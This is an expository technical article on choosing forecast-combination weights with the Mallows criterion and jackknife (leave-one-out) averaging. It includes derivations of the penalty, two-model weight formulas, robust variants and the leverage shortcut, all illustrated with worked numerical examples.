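# Choosing forecast-combination weights with Mallows and leave-out criteria, and what estimation error does to the forecasts

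## Combining forecasts and the error to be minimised

A combined forecast is a weighted average of several forecasts of the same quantity. Economists combine forecasts of output, inflation and interest rates, and *Forecast combinations* (Wang, Hyndman and colleagues, 2022) lists further uses in retail, energy and epidemiology. The component forecasts may come from experts, or from several statistical models that one forecaster has estimated on the same data. Statisticians also call the second case model averaging.

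One family of methods for choosing the weights estimates the combined forecast's squared error on new data as a function of the weights, then picks the weights that minimise this estimate. Mallows model averaging, jackknife model averaging and leave-h-out averaging belong to this family. Sampling error in the estimate carries over into the weights, and much of the literature is about whether such weights still give better forecasts than a plain average or a single well-chosen model.

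In *Advanced Time Series and Forecasting Lecture 1 Forecasting*, Bruce Hansen (2012) fitted thirteen autoregressions to quarterly US GDP growth from 1960 to early 2012. An autoregression of order k, or AR(k), is a linear regression of a series on its previous k values. For the second quarter of 2012, the AR(1) and AR(4) both gave annualised growth of 2.59 per cent, the AR(0) (just the historical mean) gave 2.99, and the AR(12) gave 3.45. The AR(2), which ranked best on four standard selection criteria, gave 2.65. The simple average of all thirteen forecasts is 2.84.

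### The combined forecast and its notation

Let $y_t$ be the series and $n$ the number of observations. The forecaster, standing at period $n$, wants $y_{n+h}$, where $h$ is the horizon; $h=1$ means the very next period. The regressors $x_t$ are variables already observable $h$ periods before $t$, such as past values of the series or of interest rates. The outcome splits into a predictable part and noise:

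$$y_t = \mu_t + e_t, \qquad \mu_t = \sum_{j=1}^{\infty} a_j x_{jt}, \qquad E(e_t \mid x_t) = 0, \qquad E(e_t^2 \mid x_t) = \sigma^2 .$$

No forecast made from $x_t$ can have a smaller expected squared error than $\mu_t$, and $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance. The sum is infinite to reflect Hansen's (2008) argument, in *Least-squares forecast averaging*, that the truth is more complex than any model a forecaster can estimate. Every model is then an approximation, so Hansen argues that forecasters should not aim to find the "true" one.

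There are $M$ models. Model $m$ uses $k(m)$ of the regressors, whose sample values form the matrix $X(m)$ with $n$ rows and $k(m)$ columns. Least squares gives the coefficients $\hat a(m)$, the forecast $f(m) = x_{n+h}(m)'\hat a(m)$ and the fitted values $P(m)y$, where

$$P(m) = X(m)\left(X(m)'X(m)\right)^{-1}X(m)' .$$

The combined forecast multiplies each model's forecast by a weight and adds up:

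$$f(w) = \sum_{m=1}^{M} w(m) f(m), \qquad w = (w(1), \dots, w(M)) .$$

Because each $f(m)$ is linear in its coefficients, the combined forecast equals a single forecast made with the weighted average of the models' coefficients, counting a coefficient as zero wherever a model omits the regressor. The fitted values of the combination are $P(w)y$ with $P(w) = \sum_m w(m)P(m)$, and its effective number of parameters is $k(w) = \sum_m w(m)k(m)$, which need not be a whole number.

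Most of the methods require weights that are non-negative and sum to one. The set of all such weight vectors is the unit simplex, which is a line segment for two models and a triangle for three. Each corner puts all the weight on one model, so model selection is a special case of combination, and the centre weights all models equally. Forecasters have long argued over the restriction. According to *Simple Inference on a Simplex-Valued Weight* (2025), its defenders hold that it makes the combined forecast less variable.

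Models are nested when each larger one contains all the regressors of the smaller ones. The thirteen autoregressions are nested, but a model with only housing starts and a model with only interest rates are not. Nesting requires an order for the regressors, and while lags have a natural order, economic indicators often do not. Nesting makes the effect of averaging easy to see. Suppose three nested models contain one, two and three regressors, the regressors are uncorrelated in the sample, and the weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Averaging then leaves the first coefficient as the largest model estimated it, multiplies the second by 0.5 and multiplies the third by 0.2. Hansen (2007), in *Least Squares Model Averaging*, points out this resemblance to shrinkage, the statistical practice of pulling uncertain estimates towards zero. Wan, Zhang and Zou (2010), in *Least squares model averaging by Mallows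 criterion*, questioned his reliance on strict nesting.

### Noise, bias and variance

The mean squared forecast error (MSFE) of a combination is the expected squared gap between forecast and outcome. The future noise has mean zero given everything the forecaster knows at period $n$, so no cross term survives:

$$\mathrm{MSFE}(w) = E\left(y_{n+h} - f(w)\right)^2 = \sigma^2 + E\left(\mu_{n+h} - f(w)\right)^2 .$$

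Nobody can do anything about $\sigma^2$. The second term is the estimation risk, and it depends on the weights. To split it further, take a single model and average the squared gap between $\mu_t$ and the fitted value over the sample, holding the regressors fixed:

$$\frac{1}{n}E\left\lVert \mu - P(m)y \right\rVert^2 = \frac{b(m)}{n} + \frac{\sigma^2 k(m)}{n}, \qquad b(m) = \left\lVert (I - P(m))\mu \right\rVert^2 .$$

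Here $b(m)$ is squared bias, the part of $\mu$ that the model's regressors cannot reproduce however well the forecaster estimates their coefficients. The other piece is variance from the estimated coefficients. Each one adds $\sigma^2$ to the sum over the sample, whether or not its regressor is of any use. (This is an error within the sample. For stationary data, meaning data whose statistical behaviour does not drift over time, Hansen showed in 2008 that it approximately equals the estimation risk of the one-step forecast, because in large samples the newest regressors are nearly independent of the estimated coefficients.)

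Adding regressors to a model therefore raises its variance but may reduce its bias. An extra regressor reduces the expected squared error only if it lowers $b(m)$ by more than $\sigma^2$.

Now average two nested models, with weight $w(1)$ on the small one and the rest on the large one. Write $B = b(1) - b(2)$ for the extra bias of the small model and $V = \sigma^2(k(2) - k(1))$ for the extra variance of the large one. The algebra in Hansen's 2007 paper reduces to

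$$n \times \text{risk} = b(2) + \sigma^2 k(1) + w(1)^2 B + \left(1 - w(1)\right)^2 V .$$

The weights are squared in the last two terms. If all the weight is on the large model, moving a hundredth of it to the small one cuts the extra variance by about two per cent and adds only one ten-thousandth of the extra bias. The same holds in the other direction. Unless the two biases are equal, the best weight therefore lies strictly between zero and one, at $w(1) = V/(B+V)$. The last two terms then add up to $BV/(B+V)$, which is smaller than both $B$ and $V$, so the best average has a lower error than either model.

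As an invented example, let $\sigma^2 = 1$ and $n = 100$. The small model has 2 coefficients and a squared bias of 7, and the large one has 6 coefficients and a squared bias of 1, so their summed risks are $7+2=9$ and $1+6=7$. The best weight on the small model is $4/(6+4) = 0.4$, which gives an average with a risk of 5.4. Equal weights give 5.5. The best average cuts estimation risk by nearly a quarter relative to the better single model, but it lowers the MSFE, which includes the noise, only from 1.070 to 1.054. Gains from weighting are often about this size, and a small error in the weights is enough to cancel them.

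The weight of 0.4 is an oracle weight because computing it requires $b(1)$, $b(2)$ and $\sigma^2$, which no forecaster knows. With oracle knowledge, averaging can never do worse than selection, since it can always put all the weight on one model. Xu and Zhang (2022), in *From Model Selection to Model Averaging*, examine whether the improvement is substantial when models are nested. *Non-nested least-squares model averaging* (2026) gives a reason to expect larger gains without nesting, since models with different regressors can each capture part of the signal that the others miss.

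### Why the fit in the sample misleads

The obvious substitute for the unknown MSFE is the average squared residual, the error of the fitted values on the data that produced them. It is too small, and more so for larger models. In expectation, the sum of squared residuals of model $m$ is

$$E\left\lVert y - P(m)y \right\rVert^2 = n\sigma^2 + b(m) - \sigma^2 k(m),$$

whereas $n$ times the MSFE is approximately $n\sigma^2 + b(m) + \sigma^2 k(m)$. The bias enters both in the same way and the variance enters with opposite signs. Least squares bends each coefficient towards the noise that happens to be in the sample. That lowers the residuals by $\sigma^2$ per coefficient, and since new data have different noise, it raises the error of forecasts by the same amount. The shortfall is $2\sigma^2 k(m)$, or $2\sigma^2 k(w)$ for a combination.

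In the numerical example, the expected sum of squared residuals is 105 for the small model and 95 for the large one. On new data, the expected sums of squared errors are 109 and 107. The large model is better, but the residuals overstate its advantage by a factor of five.

Among nested models, adding regressors never raises the sum of squared residuals, and no average of the models fits the sample better than the largest one. A forecaster who minimised squared residuals over the unit simplex would therefore put all the weight on the largest model, whatever the data. A usable criterion has to correct for the amount by which squared residuals understate forecast error. The Mallows criterion adds an estimate of that amount as a penalty, and leave-out criteria avoid the understatement by predicting each observation from coefficients estimated without that observation.

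### Rival weighting schemes

Several other schemes serve as competitors in the simulations and applications. Two of them need a record of past forecasts. For each period $t$ among the last $P+1$, the forecaster estimates model $m$ on the data before $t$ only and computes the forecast $\tilde f_t(m)$; the mean of the squared errors is $\tilde\sigma^2(m)$. Two others use information criteria, which score a model by its fit and its size. With $\hat\sigma^2(m)$ for the average squared residual, these are

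$$\mathrm{AIC}(m) = n\ln\hat\sigma^2(m) + 2k(m), \qquad \mathrm{BIC}(m) = n\ln\hat\sigma^2(m) + k(m)\ln n .$$

| Scheme | Weight on model $m$ |
|---|---|
| Equal weights | $1/M$ |
| Model selection | 1 for the model with the best criterion value, 0 for the others |
| Bates and Granger (1969) | $\tilde\sigma^{-2}(m) \,/\, \sum_{j}\tilde\sigma^{-2}(j)$ |
| Granger and Ramanathan (1984) | the $w(m)$ that minimise $\sum_{t=n-P}^{n}\left(y_t - \sum_{m} w(m)\tilde f_t(m)\right)^2$ |
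| Smoothed AIC | $\exp(-\mathrm{AIC}(m)/2) \,/\, \sum_{j}\exp(-\mathrm{AIC}(j)/2)$ |
| Smoothed BIC | $\exp(-\mathrm{BIC}(m)/2) \,/\, \sum_{j}\exp(-\mathrm{BIC}(j)/2)$ |

Equal weights don't need to be estimated, and their record is strong. The Bates and Granger weights are often close to equal because the past error variances of rival models tend to be similar, as Hansen (2012) observes in *Time Series and Forecasting Lecture 2 Nowcasting, Forecast Combination, Variance Forecasting*. Granger and Ramanathan's weights are the coefficients from a regression of outcomes on past forecasts. Without restrictions, they can be negative or far above one. A constrained version requires them to be non-negative and sum to one.

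The exponential weights are very sensitive to small differences in the criterion. In the GDP example the BIC was 472 for the AR(2), 473 for the AR(1) and 477 for the AR(3), so under smoothed BIC the AR(1) gets 61 per cent of the AR(2)'s weight and the AR(3) only 8 per cent. Smoothed BIC weights approximate the probability that each model is the true one, assuming that one of them is and that all were equally likely beforehand. They are not designed to minimise forecast error. Smoothed AIC weights are not either, and the lecture notes *Model Averaging* (2019) report that they perform very well in simulations but have no formal justification.

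### From Bates and Granger to Hansen

Wang and colleagues trace the averaging of opinions to Francis Galton, who found in 1906 that the average of 787 guesses at the weight of an ox was remarkably close to the truth. The academic literature starts with work by Reid in 1968 and 1969, which Clemen (1989), in *Combining forecasts*, lists alongside that of Bates and Granger. Bates and Granger's 1969 paper, which Cambridge University Press put online as *The Combination of Forecasts* (2010), combined two sets of forecasts of airline passenger numbers and showed that the combination could have a lower mean squared error than either set. Granger (2001) later explained that the weights summed to one because he and Bates assumed each forecast was unbiased, and this constraint kept the combination unbiased too.

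Bates and Granger also derived the weights that minimise the error variance of the combination. Their general form is $\Sigma^{-1}\mathbf{1}/(\mathbf{1}'\Sigma^{-1}\mathbf{1})$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the forecast errors and $\mathbf{1}$ is a vector of ones. Because $\Sigma$ has to be estimated, estimation error in the weights was an issue almost from the beginning. Bates and Granger suggested ignoring the correlations between errors, which gives the inverse-error weights in the table. Newbold and Granger (1974) found, with more series and more forecasts, that this did better than using the correlations. Granger and Ramanathan (1984) recast the problem as a regression.

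A separate line of work dealt with choosing a single regression. Mallows (1973) introduced the criterion now named after him in *Some Comments on C P*. Akaike published his criterion the same year, and Schwarz published the BIC in 1978. Li proved in 1987 that selection by Mallows' criterion is asymptotically optimal, meaning that in large samples the chosen model's squared error matches that of the best model available.

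In 2007 Hansen combined the two lines of work by minimising Mallows' criterion over weight vectors instead of over models, and he extended Li's optimality proof to averages with weights from a discrete grid. In 2008 he applied the method to forecasting and showed that the criterion is an approximately unbiased estimate of the one-step MSFE for stationary time series. The optimality proof still covered only independent observations, and he left the extension to dependent data as a conjecture.

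## The Mallows criterion for one-step forecasts

Mallows model averaging (MMA) corrects the squared residuals of a combination for their expected shortfall of $2\sigma^2 k(w)$ and picks the weights that make the corrected sum smallest. In Hansen's 2008 paper the criterion is

$$C(w)=\lVert y-P(w)y\rVert^2+2s^2\sum_{m=1}^{M}w(m)k(m),\qquad s^2=\frac{\lVert y-P(M)y\rVert^2}{n-k(M)},$$

in which model $M$ is the largest. The first term is the sum of squared residuals of the combination. The second adds $2s^2$ for every coefficient of every model, scaled by the model's weight. Since $\sigma^2$ is unknown, $s^2$ takes its place. It is the usual estimate of the noise variance from the largest model.

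To compute the weights, the forecaster estimates each model once, on the whole sample, and keeps its residuals $\hat e(m)$. The residuals of the combination are the weighted average of these, so

$$C(w)=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sum_{l=1}^{M}w(m)w(l)\,\hat e(m)'\hat e(l)+2s^2\sum_{m=1}^{M}w(m)k(m).$$

The Mallows criterion is a quadratic function of the weights, so minimising it over the unit simplex is a standard quadratic programming problem that can be solved quickly even with many models.

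As Hansen noted in his 2012 lecture, the constrained Granger–Ramanathan weights come from the same kind of calculation, but with past forecast errors in place of residuals and no penalty. MMA needs no past forecasts, so the forecaster does not have to give up part of the sample to produce them. However, it requires every model's residuals and parameter count, so it cannot combine expert forecasts or those from any method whose workings the forecaster cannot see.

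### Deriving the penalty

Fix a weight vector $w$ and, for the moment, hold the regressors fixed too. The residual vector of the combination is $e+(\mu-P(w)y)$, the noise plus the gap between the predictable part and the fitted values. Squaring it gives

$$\lVert y-P(w)y\rVert^2=\lVert\mu-P(w)y\rVert^2+e'e+2e'\left(\mu-P(w)y\right).$$

The expectation of the first term on the right is $n$ times the estimation risk within the sample, $L(w)=\frac1n E\lVert\mu-P(w)y\rVert^2$, which is what the forecaster would like to know. The second term does not depend on the weights, so it cannot affect which weights are best. The cross term remains. Substituting $P(w)y=P(w)\mu+P(w)e$ splits it into

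$$2e'\left(\mu-P(w)y\right)=2e'\left(I-P(w)\right)\mu-2e'P(w)e .$$

The first piece has mean zero because it multiplies the errors, which have mean zero, by fixed numbers. The mean of $e'P(w)e$ is positive because $P(w)e$, the part of the errors that enters the fitted values, is positively correlated with the errors themselves.

To find the mean, take one model and write the product out as $e'P(m)e=\sum_i\sum_j P_{ij}(m)e_ie_j$. If the errors are uncorrelated, every product with $i\neq j$ averages to zero. If they also have a common variance, the remaining terms average to $\sigma^2$ times the sum of the diagonal elements of $P(m)$, its trace. A trace does not change when the factors of a product rotate, so

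$$\mathrm{tr}\,P(m)=\mathrm{tr}\left[X(m)\left(X(m)'X(m)\right)^{-1}X(m)'\right]=\mathrm{tr}\left[\left(X(m)'X(m)\right)^{-1}X(m)'X(m)\right]=k(m),$$

the trace of an identity matrix with $k(m)$ rows. Averaging over models gives $E\left[e'P(w)e\right]=\sigma^2k(w)$. Putting the pieces together,

$$E\lVert y-P(w)y\rVert^2=nL(w)+n\sigma^2-2\sigma^2k(w),$$

and therefore, as long as $s^2$ equals $\sigma^2$ on average,

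$$E\left[C(w)\right]=n\left(L(w)+\sigma^2\right).$$

Hansen proved this in 2007 for independent observations. In the earlier example, the two models have expected squared residuals of 105 and 95. Adding the penalties of 4 and 12 gives 109 and 107, which are their expected squared errors on new data. The average with weight 0.4 on the small model has an expected criterion of 105.4, so the expected criterion ranks the two models and their average in the same order as their risks.

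The derivation uses only the fact that the fitted values are a fixed matrix times $y$. The lecture notes *Model Averaging* therefore give the penalty as $2\sigma^2\,\mathrm{tr}\,P(w)$, which covers any linear method of fitting, including kernel regression. The derivation also does not require nested models. Hansen's papers assumed nesting, but Wan and colleagues removed that restriction.

The calculation treats $w$ as given, so it shows that $C(w)$ is an unbiased estimate of $n(L(w)+\sigma^2)$ only for weights fixed in advance. At the weights that minimise it, $C(w)$ tends to be too low, because the minimum tends to fall where the estimate errs downwards.

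### Lagged values among the regressors

In an autoregression the regressors are past values of the series, and the error of one period becomes part of the regressors of the next. Averaging over the errors while holding the regressors fixed is then impossible, and the exact result above fails. Hansen's 2008 paper replaces it with a large-sample result. For a single model,

$$e'P(m)e=\left(\frac{X(m)'e}{\sqrt n}\right)'\left(\frac{X(m)'X(m)}{n}\right)^{-1}\left(\frac{X(m)'e}{\sqrt n}\right).$$

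If the data are stationary and ergodic, averages over a long stretch of time approach the population mean, so the matrix in the middle approaches the inverse of a constant matrix $V$. The vector on either side of it approaches a normal vector with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2V$. The product therefore approaches $\sigma^2$ times a chi-square variable with $k(m)$ degrees of freedom. The mean of that variable is $k(m)$, so the penalty $2\sigma^2k(w)$ remains approximately correct.

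The theorem keeps the number of models fixed while the sample grows, so it is less reassuring for someone averaging forty models on eighty observations. It also has a small technical gap, because convergence in distribution does not imply convergence of the mean. Hansen (2014), in *Model averaging, asymptotic risk, and regressor groups*, avoids this problem by capping the loss before taking limits.

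### From the sample to the next observation

$L(w)$ measures errors at the regressor values that already occurred, whereas a forecaster cares about period $n+1$. The textbook chapter *Model Selection, Stein Shrinkage, and Model Averaging* shows that if new outcomes were drawn at the same regressor values, the squared error of predicting them would exceed the unavoidable noise by exactly $L(w)$ per observation, in any sample size. But a real forecast involves new regressor values as well as a new outcome.

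Hansen's argument for crossing this gap starts from the estimation risk of the one-step forecast. Write $\hat a(w)$ for the weighted average of the models' coefficients. Then

$$E\left(y_{n+1}-f(w)\right)^2-\sigma^2=E\left[\left(a-\hat a(w)\right)'x_{n+1}\right]^2\approx E\left[\left(a-\hat a(w)\right)'x_t\right]^2,$$

and the last expression, averaged over the sample, is $L(w)$. Stationarity is needed because it gives $x_{n+1}$ the same distribution as every $x_t$ in the sample. The coefficients also have to be nearly independent of any one period's regressors. They never are entirely, since $x_t$ went into the estimate and $x_{n+1}$ contains recent values of the series, but in a long sample a single period hardly moves $\hat a(w)$.

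The approximation gets worse as the models grow relative to the sample. Suppose the regressors are independent draws from a normal distribution and the model has no bias. The in-sample risk is then $\sigma^2k/n$, while the risk at a new observation is $\sigma^2k/(n-k-1)$. For $\sigma^2=1$, these are 0.060 and 0.065 with 100 observations and 6 coefficients, which is close enough, but 0.30 and 0.44 with 40 observations and 12 coefficients. In short samples, the criterion therefore penalises large models too lightly, even if all its assumptions hold.

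Hansen's 2012 lecture limits the method to one-step forecasts with a constant error variance, and the derivation shows why.

**Uncorrelated errors.** The trace calculation drops all products $e_ie_j$ between different periods, which assumes that the errors are uncorrelated. This is a natural assumption for one-step forecasts, because $e_t$ is the part of the outcome that can't be predicted from the past, including past errors. The residuals of a small model may still be correlated over time if it omits lags that matter, but this does no harm because the omitted lags enter through the bias. The errors of forecasts several periods ahead overlap, so the penalty is no longer right for them.

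**Constant variance.** The same calculation uses one number, $\sigma^2$, for every $E(e_t^2)$. If the variances differ, a coefficient no longer adds the same amount in every model.

The variance estimate $s^2$ is the largest model's sum of squared residuals divided by $n-k(M)$. Its expectation is $E(s^2)=\sigma^2+b(M)/(n-k(M))$, so it is unbiased only if the largest model has no bias. In the running example the excess is $1/94$, about one per cent. With 40 observations, 4 coefficients and a squared bias of 18, the excess would be a half and the penalty would be 50 per cent too heavy, which would move weight towards the small models. Hansen showed in 2007 that $s^2$ converges to $\sigma^2$ if the number of coefficients in the largest model grows with the sample size, but more slowly. In a given sample, a larger model has less bias but leaves fewer degrees of freedom, which makes $s^2$ noisier.

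### The weight on the larger of two models

With two nested models the minimum has a formula. Let the larger model have $q$ more regressors, let $D$ be the fall in the sum of squared residuals when the forecaster adds them, and let $v$ be the weight on the larger model. Nesting makes $\hat e(1)'\hat e(2)$ equal to $\lVert\hat e(2)\rVert^2$, so the criterion reduces to

$$C(v)=\lVert\hat e(2)\rVert^2+(1-v)^2D+2s^2\left(k(1)+vq\right).$$

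Its slope in $v$ is $-2(1-v)D+2qs^2$, which is zero where $1-v=qs^2/D$. The MMA weight on the larger model is therefore

$$\hat v=1-\frac{qs^2}{D}=1-\frac1F,\qquad F=\frac{D}{qs^2},$$

or zero if $F$ is at most 1. $F$ is the ordinary test statistic for the hypothesis that all $q$ extra coefficients are zero. Useless regressors lower the squared residuals by $q\sigma^2$ on average, which corresponds to an $F$ of about 1, so the larger model gets weight only when its extra regressors improve the fit by more than noise would.

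The formula resembles the oracle weight on the small model, $V/(B+V)$, where $B$ is the small model's extra squared bias and $V=q\sigma^2$ is the large model's extra variance. MMA replaces the unknown $V$ with its estimate $qs^2$, and the unknown $B+V$ with $D$, which equals $B+V$ on average.

If the two models again have 2 and 6 coefficients, with $s^2=1$ and $D=10$, then $F=10/4=2.5$ and the large model gets a weight of 0.6. After subtracting the large model's sum of squared residuals, the criterion is $10+4=14$ for the small model and $0+12=12$ for the large one. For the weighted average, the squared residuals contribute $0.4^2\times10=1.6$ and the penalty contributes $2\times4.4=8.8$, for a total of 10.4. The weight equals the oracle's because $D=10$ is exactly the expected value of $D$ in this example. In another sample from the same source, $D$ could be 6, which would give the large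 model a weight of one third.

Selection by Mallows' criterion compares only the two corners of the simplex and picks the larger model if $D>2qs^2$, that is, if $F$ exceeds 2. For a single extra regressor, $F$ is the square of its t-ratio (the coefficient divided by its standard error), so the criterion picks the larger model when the t-ratio exceeds 1.41 in absolute value. The threshold in a conventional 5 per cent significance test is 1.96.

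| t-ratio of the extra regressor | $F$ | Weight on larger model: Mallows selection | Weight on larger model: 5 per cent test | Weight on larger model: MMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.3 | 1.69 | 0 | 0 | 0.41 |
| 1.5 | 2.25 | 1 | 0 | 0.56 |
| 1.9 | 3.61 | 1 | 0 | 0.72 |
| 2.0 | 4.00 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 3.0 | 9.00 | 1 | 1 | 0.89 |

Suppose the small model forecasts growth of 2 per cent and the large one 3 per cent. If a minor data revision moves $F$ from 1.9 to 2.1, selection changes the forecast from 2 to 3 per cent, while the MMA forecast moves only from 2.47 to 2.52. Measured by the criterion, the gain from averaging is greatest at the switching point, $F=2$, where the two models tie and the average beats both by $qs^2/2$. The gain is $qs^2/F$ for larger $F$, and it shrinks to zero as $F$ falls from 2 to 1.

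Smoothed AIC weights also change smoothly, but they use only each model's own criterion value, so a gap of 2 between two models always gives the better one a weight of 0.73. MMA also uses the similarity of the models' residuals. With $s^2=1$, the Mallows values of two nested models differ by 2 both when one extra regressor lowers the squared residuals by 4 and when twenty extra regressors lower them by 42. MMA gives the larger model a weight of 0.75 in the first case and 0.52 in the second. In the second case, twenty useless regressors would be expected to produce nearly half of the improvement in fit, and giving the small model about half the weight removes much of the variance.

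### More than two nested models

Hansen's 2014 paper extends the formula to a longer sequence of nested models by working with cumulative weights. Let $w^*(m)=w(1)+\dots+w(m)$ be the total weight on the $m$ smallest models, and let $D(m)$ be the fall in squared residuals from model $m$ to model $m+1$, which has $q(m)$ more regressors. Apart from a constant, the criterion becomes

$$\sum_{m=1}^{M-1}\left[w^*(m)^2D(m)-2w^*(m)\,q(m)s^2\right].$$

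The criterion contains no products of different cumulative weights, so we can minimise it over each one separately, which gives $w^*(m)=q(m)s^2/D(m)$. This is the two-model rule applied to each step of the sequence.

The separate answers are valid only if they rise with $m$ and stay below one, since a cumulative weight cannot fall or exceed one. Suppose three models have 2, 4 and 6 coefficients, and $s^2=1$. If the first step lowers the sum of squared residuals by 8 and the second by 3, the cumulative weights are 0.25 and 0.67, and the models get 0.25, 0.42 and 0.33. If the first step instead lowers it by 3 and the second by 8, the separate answers are 0.67 and 0.25, which is impossible. Minimizing the criterion then gives the middle model no weight and treats the two steps as one, with four extra regressors and a fall of 11, so the smallest model gets 0.36 and the largest 0.64. The middle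 model drops out because the regressors it adds reduce the squared residuals by less per regressor than those added by the largest model.

### Other penalties and other losses

Several later criteria keep this structure and change only each model's contribution to the penalty. With a general penalty $2\sum_m w(m)T(m)$, the weight on the larger of two nested models is $1-(T(2)-T(1))/D$, or zero if that is negative. For MMA, $T(2)-T(1)$ is $qs^2$. Hansen (2014) points out that $(q-2)s^2$ would give the James–Stein estimator, a shrinkage method from 1961 in which the amount of shrinkage depends on the data. The two hardly differ when $q$ is large. But with $q=4$, $s^2=1$ and $D=10$, the larger model gets a weight of 0.8 under James–Stein and 0.6 under MMA.

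A second variant of the Mallows criterion allows for the variance estimate's dependence on $y$, the same outcomes used to compute the fitted values. Zhang and others derived it in 2015 from the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, and *A theoretical comparison of weight constraints in forecast combination and model averaging* (Zou, Vasnev and colleagues, 2025) compares it with the Mallows criterion. The variant subtracts a further term, $2y'P(w)'\,\partial\hat\sigma^2/\partial y$, which is exactly zero when the variance estimate is $s^2$ from a largest model that contains every regressor. The derivative is then proportional to the largest model's residuals, which are orthogonal to the fitted values of every model. The two criteria give different weights only when the variance estimate comes from another source, such as a smaller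 model.

The number of coefficients can be the wrong measure of how much noise a model fits. In the draft *Averaging Estimators for Regressions with a Possible Structural Break*, Hansen (2007) considers a regression whose coefficients may change once, at an unknown date. Choosing the best-fitting date by least squares makes the model fit extra noise. With one regressor, and with the first and last 15 per cent of the sample excluded as possible dates, he counts the break as 2.49 coefficients, although it adds only one. This value is a compromise, because the correct one depends on the unknown size and date of the break. The weight on the break model is again one minus the penalty divided by a test statistic.

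Wang and Zou (2019), in *An outlier-robust model averaging approach by Mallows-type criterion*, change the loss. A single extreme observation can dominate a sum of squares and so decide the weights. They replace the square by a loss function $\rho$ that grows more slowly, both when they estimate each model and in the criterion

$$\sum_{t=1}^{n}\rho\left(\hat e_t(w)\right)+C_\rho\,k(w).$$

The factor $C_\rho$ is the variance of the slope of the loss at the errors, divided by the curvature of the expected loss. For squared loss, the slope is $2e$, with variance $4\sigma^2$, and the curvature is 2, so $C_\rho=2\sigma^2$, as in Hansen's criterion. For absolute loss, the slope is plus or minus one and the curvature is twice the density of the errors at zero, so $C_\rho=1/(2f(0))$. Wang and Zou estimate that density from the residuals.

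Their other choice is Huber's loss, which is quadratic for errors up to 1.345 and linear beyond. A residual of 10 adds 100 to a sum of squares but about 25 to a sum of Huber losses. The weights are chosen to make the absolute or Huber error small, so they may not minimize the MSFE. The derivation also assumes independent errors, so it does not cover autoregressions. Wang and Zou recommend ordinary Mallows averaging for data without outliers.

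Hansen's 2012 lecture allows for unequal error variances by replacing $\sigma^2k(m)$ in the penalty with an estimate of $\mathrm{tr}\left(Q(m)^{-1}\Omega(m)\right)$, where $Q(m)$ is the mean of $x_t(m)x_t(m)'$ and $\Omega(m)$ is the mean of $x_t(m)x_t(m)'e_t^2$. If the variance is constant, $\Omega(m)=\sigma^2Q(m)$ and the trace equals $\sigma^2k(m)$. A regressor adds more than $\sigma^2$ to the trace if its extreme values tend to coincide with volatile periods.

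## Leave-one-out averaging when error variances differ

Hansen's trace penalty frees the Mallows criterion from the assumption of equal error variances by estimating a separate charge for each model. Jackknife model averaging (JMA) needs no penalty at all, because it judges the weights by predictions of observations that the estimates have not used. Hansen and Racine (2012), in *Jackknife model averaging*, proposed it for regressions with heteroskedastic errors, meaning errors whose variance differs from one observation to another. The procedure has four steps:

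1. Leave out observation $t$, estimate model $m$ by least squares on the other $n-1$ observations, and use the coefficients to predict $y_t$. Call the prediction $\tilde y_t(m)$.
2. Do this for every observation and every model, and stack the predictions in a matrix with one row per observation and one column per model.
3. Find the weights on the unit simplex that minimise

$$\mathrm{CV}(w)=\frac1n\sum_{t=1}^{n}\Big(y_t-\sum_{m=1}^{M}w(m)\,\tilde y_t(m)\Big)^2 .$$

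4. Apply these weights to the forecasts of the models estimated on the whole sample.

Step 3 is the constrained Granger–Ramanathan regression of the outcomes on the columns of the matrix, with leave-one-out predictions instead of past forecasts, so it can use all $n$ observations. Wolpert (1992) and Breiman (1996) had already proposed similar weights under the name stacking, with simulations but no theory. Hansen and Racine discovered this earlier work only after submitting their paper.

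### Why the criterion needs no penalty

If the observations are independent, the noise in $y_t$ is unrelated to its leave-one-out prediction, because the coefficients are estimated without $y_t$. The expected squared error is therefore the noise variance plus the estimation risk of a combination estimated on $n-1$ observations. For weights fixed in advance, this makes $\mathrm{CV}(w)$ an unbiased estimate of the MSFE with $n-1$ observations, even when the error variances differ.

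The Mallows derivation needed a penalty because of the term $e'P(w)e$, which includes the square of each error. Leave-one-out predictions are also linear in $y$, but their matrix has zeros on the diagonal, so the corresponding term contains only products of errors from different observations, which average to zero. Hansen and Racine describe their criterion as "a Mallows criterion without the need for a penalty".

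The leave-one-out criterion also corrects for the Mallows penalty being too small in short samples. In the earlier case of 40 observations and 12 coefficients, the true MSFE is 1.44. The Mallows criterion, divided by $n$, averages 1.30. The leave-one-out criterion averages 1.46, slightly too high because each fit uses 39 observations instead of 40.

In a time series, leaving out period $t$ does not fully remove $y_t$ from the estimation data, because $y_t$ is also a regressor for later periods. Hansen and Racine proved their optimality theorem only for random samples. They expected the method to work for time series whose errors cannot be predicted from the past, which covers one-step forecasts but not forecasts with overlapping errors.

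### The leverage shortcut

Taken literally, step 2 requires $nM$ regressions, or 2,600 for thirteen autoregressions on 200 quarters. Least squares makes them unnecessary. The leverage of observation $t$ in model $m$ is the $t$-th diagonal element of $P(m)$,

$$p_t(m)=x_t(m)'\left(X(m)'X(m)\right)^{-1}x_t(m).$$

The leverage of observation $t$ is the amount by which its fitted value rises when $y_t$ rises by one. Leverages lie between zero and one and add up to $k(m)$ over the sample. They are high for observations with unusual regressor values.

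To get the leave-one-out residual, replace $y_t$ in the full sample by its own leave-one-out prediction $\tilde y_t$, and estimate the model again. The coefficients are the same as without observation $t$, because a point that lies exactly on the fitted line does not pull it anywhere. The fitted value for observation $t$ is now $\tilde y_t$. But $y_t$ has changed by $\tilde y_t-y_t$, so the original fitted value $\hat y_t$ must have changed by $p_t(\tilde y_t-y_t)$. Hence $\tilde y_t=\hat y_t-p_t(y_t-\tilde y_t)$, and rearranging gives

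$$\tilde e_t(m)=y_t-\tilde y_t(m)=\frac{\hat e_t(m)}{1-p_t(m)} .$$

The leave-one-out residual is the ordinary residual divided by one minus the leverage. For example, if the model is a plain mean and the data are 1, 2 and 6, the mean is 3. The last observation has a residual of 3 and a leverage of one third, so the formula gives $3/(2/3)=4.5$. Leaving that observation out and refitting gives the same result, since the mean of 1 and 2 is 1.5 and $6-1.5=4.5$.

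Each model therefore needs only one regression. If $\tilde E$ is the matrix of leave-one-out residuals with one column per model, the criterion is $w'\tilde E'\tilde E\,w/n$. Minimising it is a quadratic programme, as in MMA.

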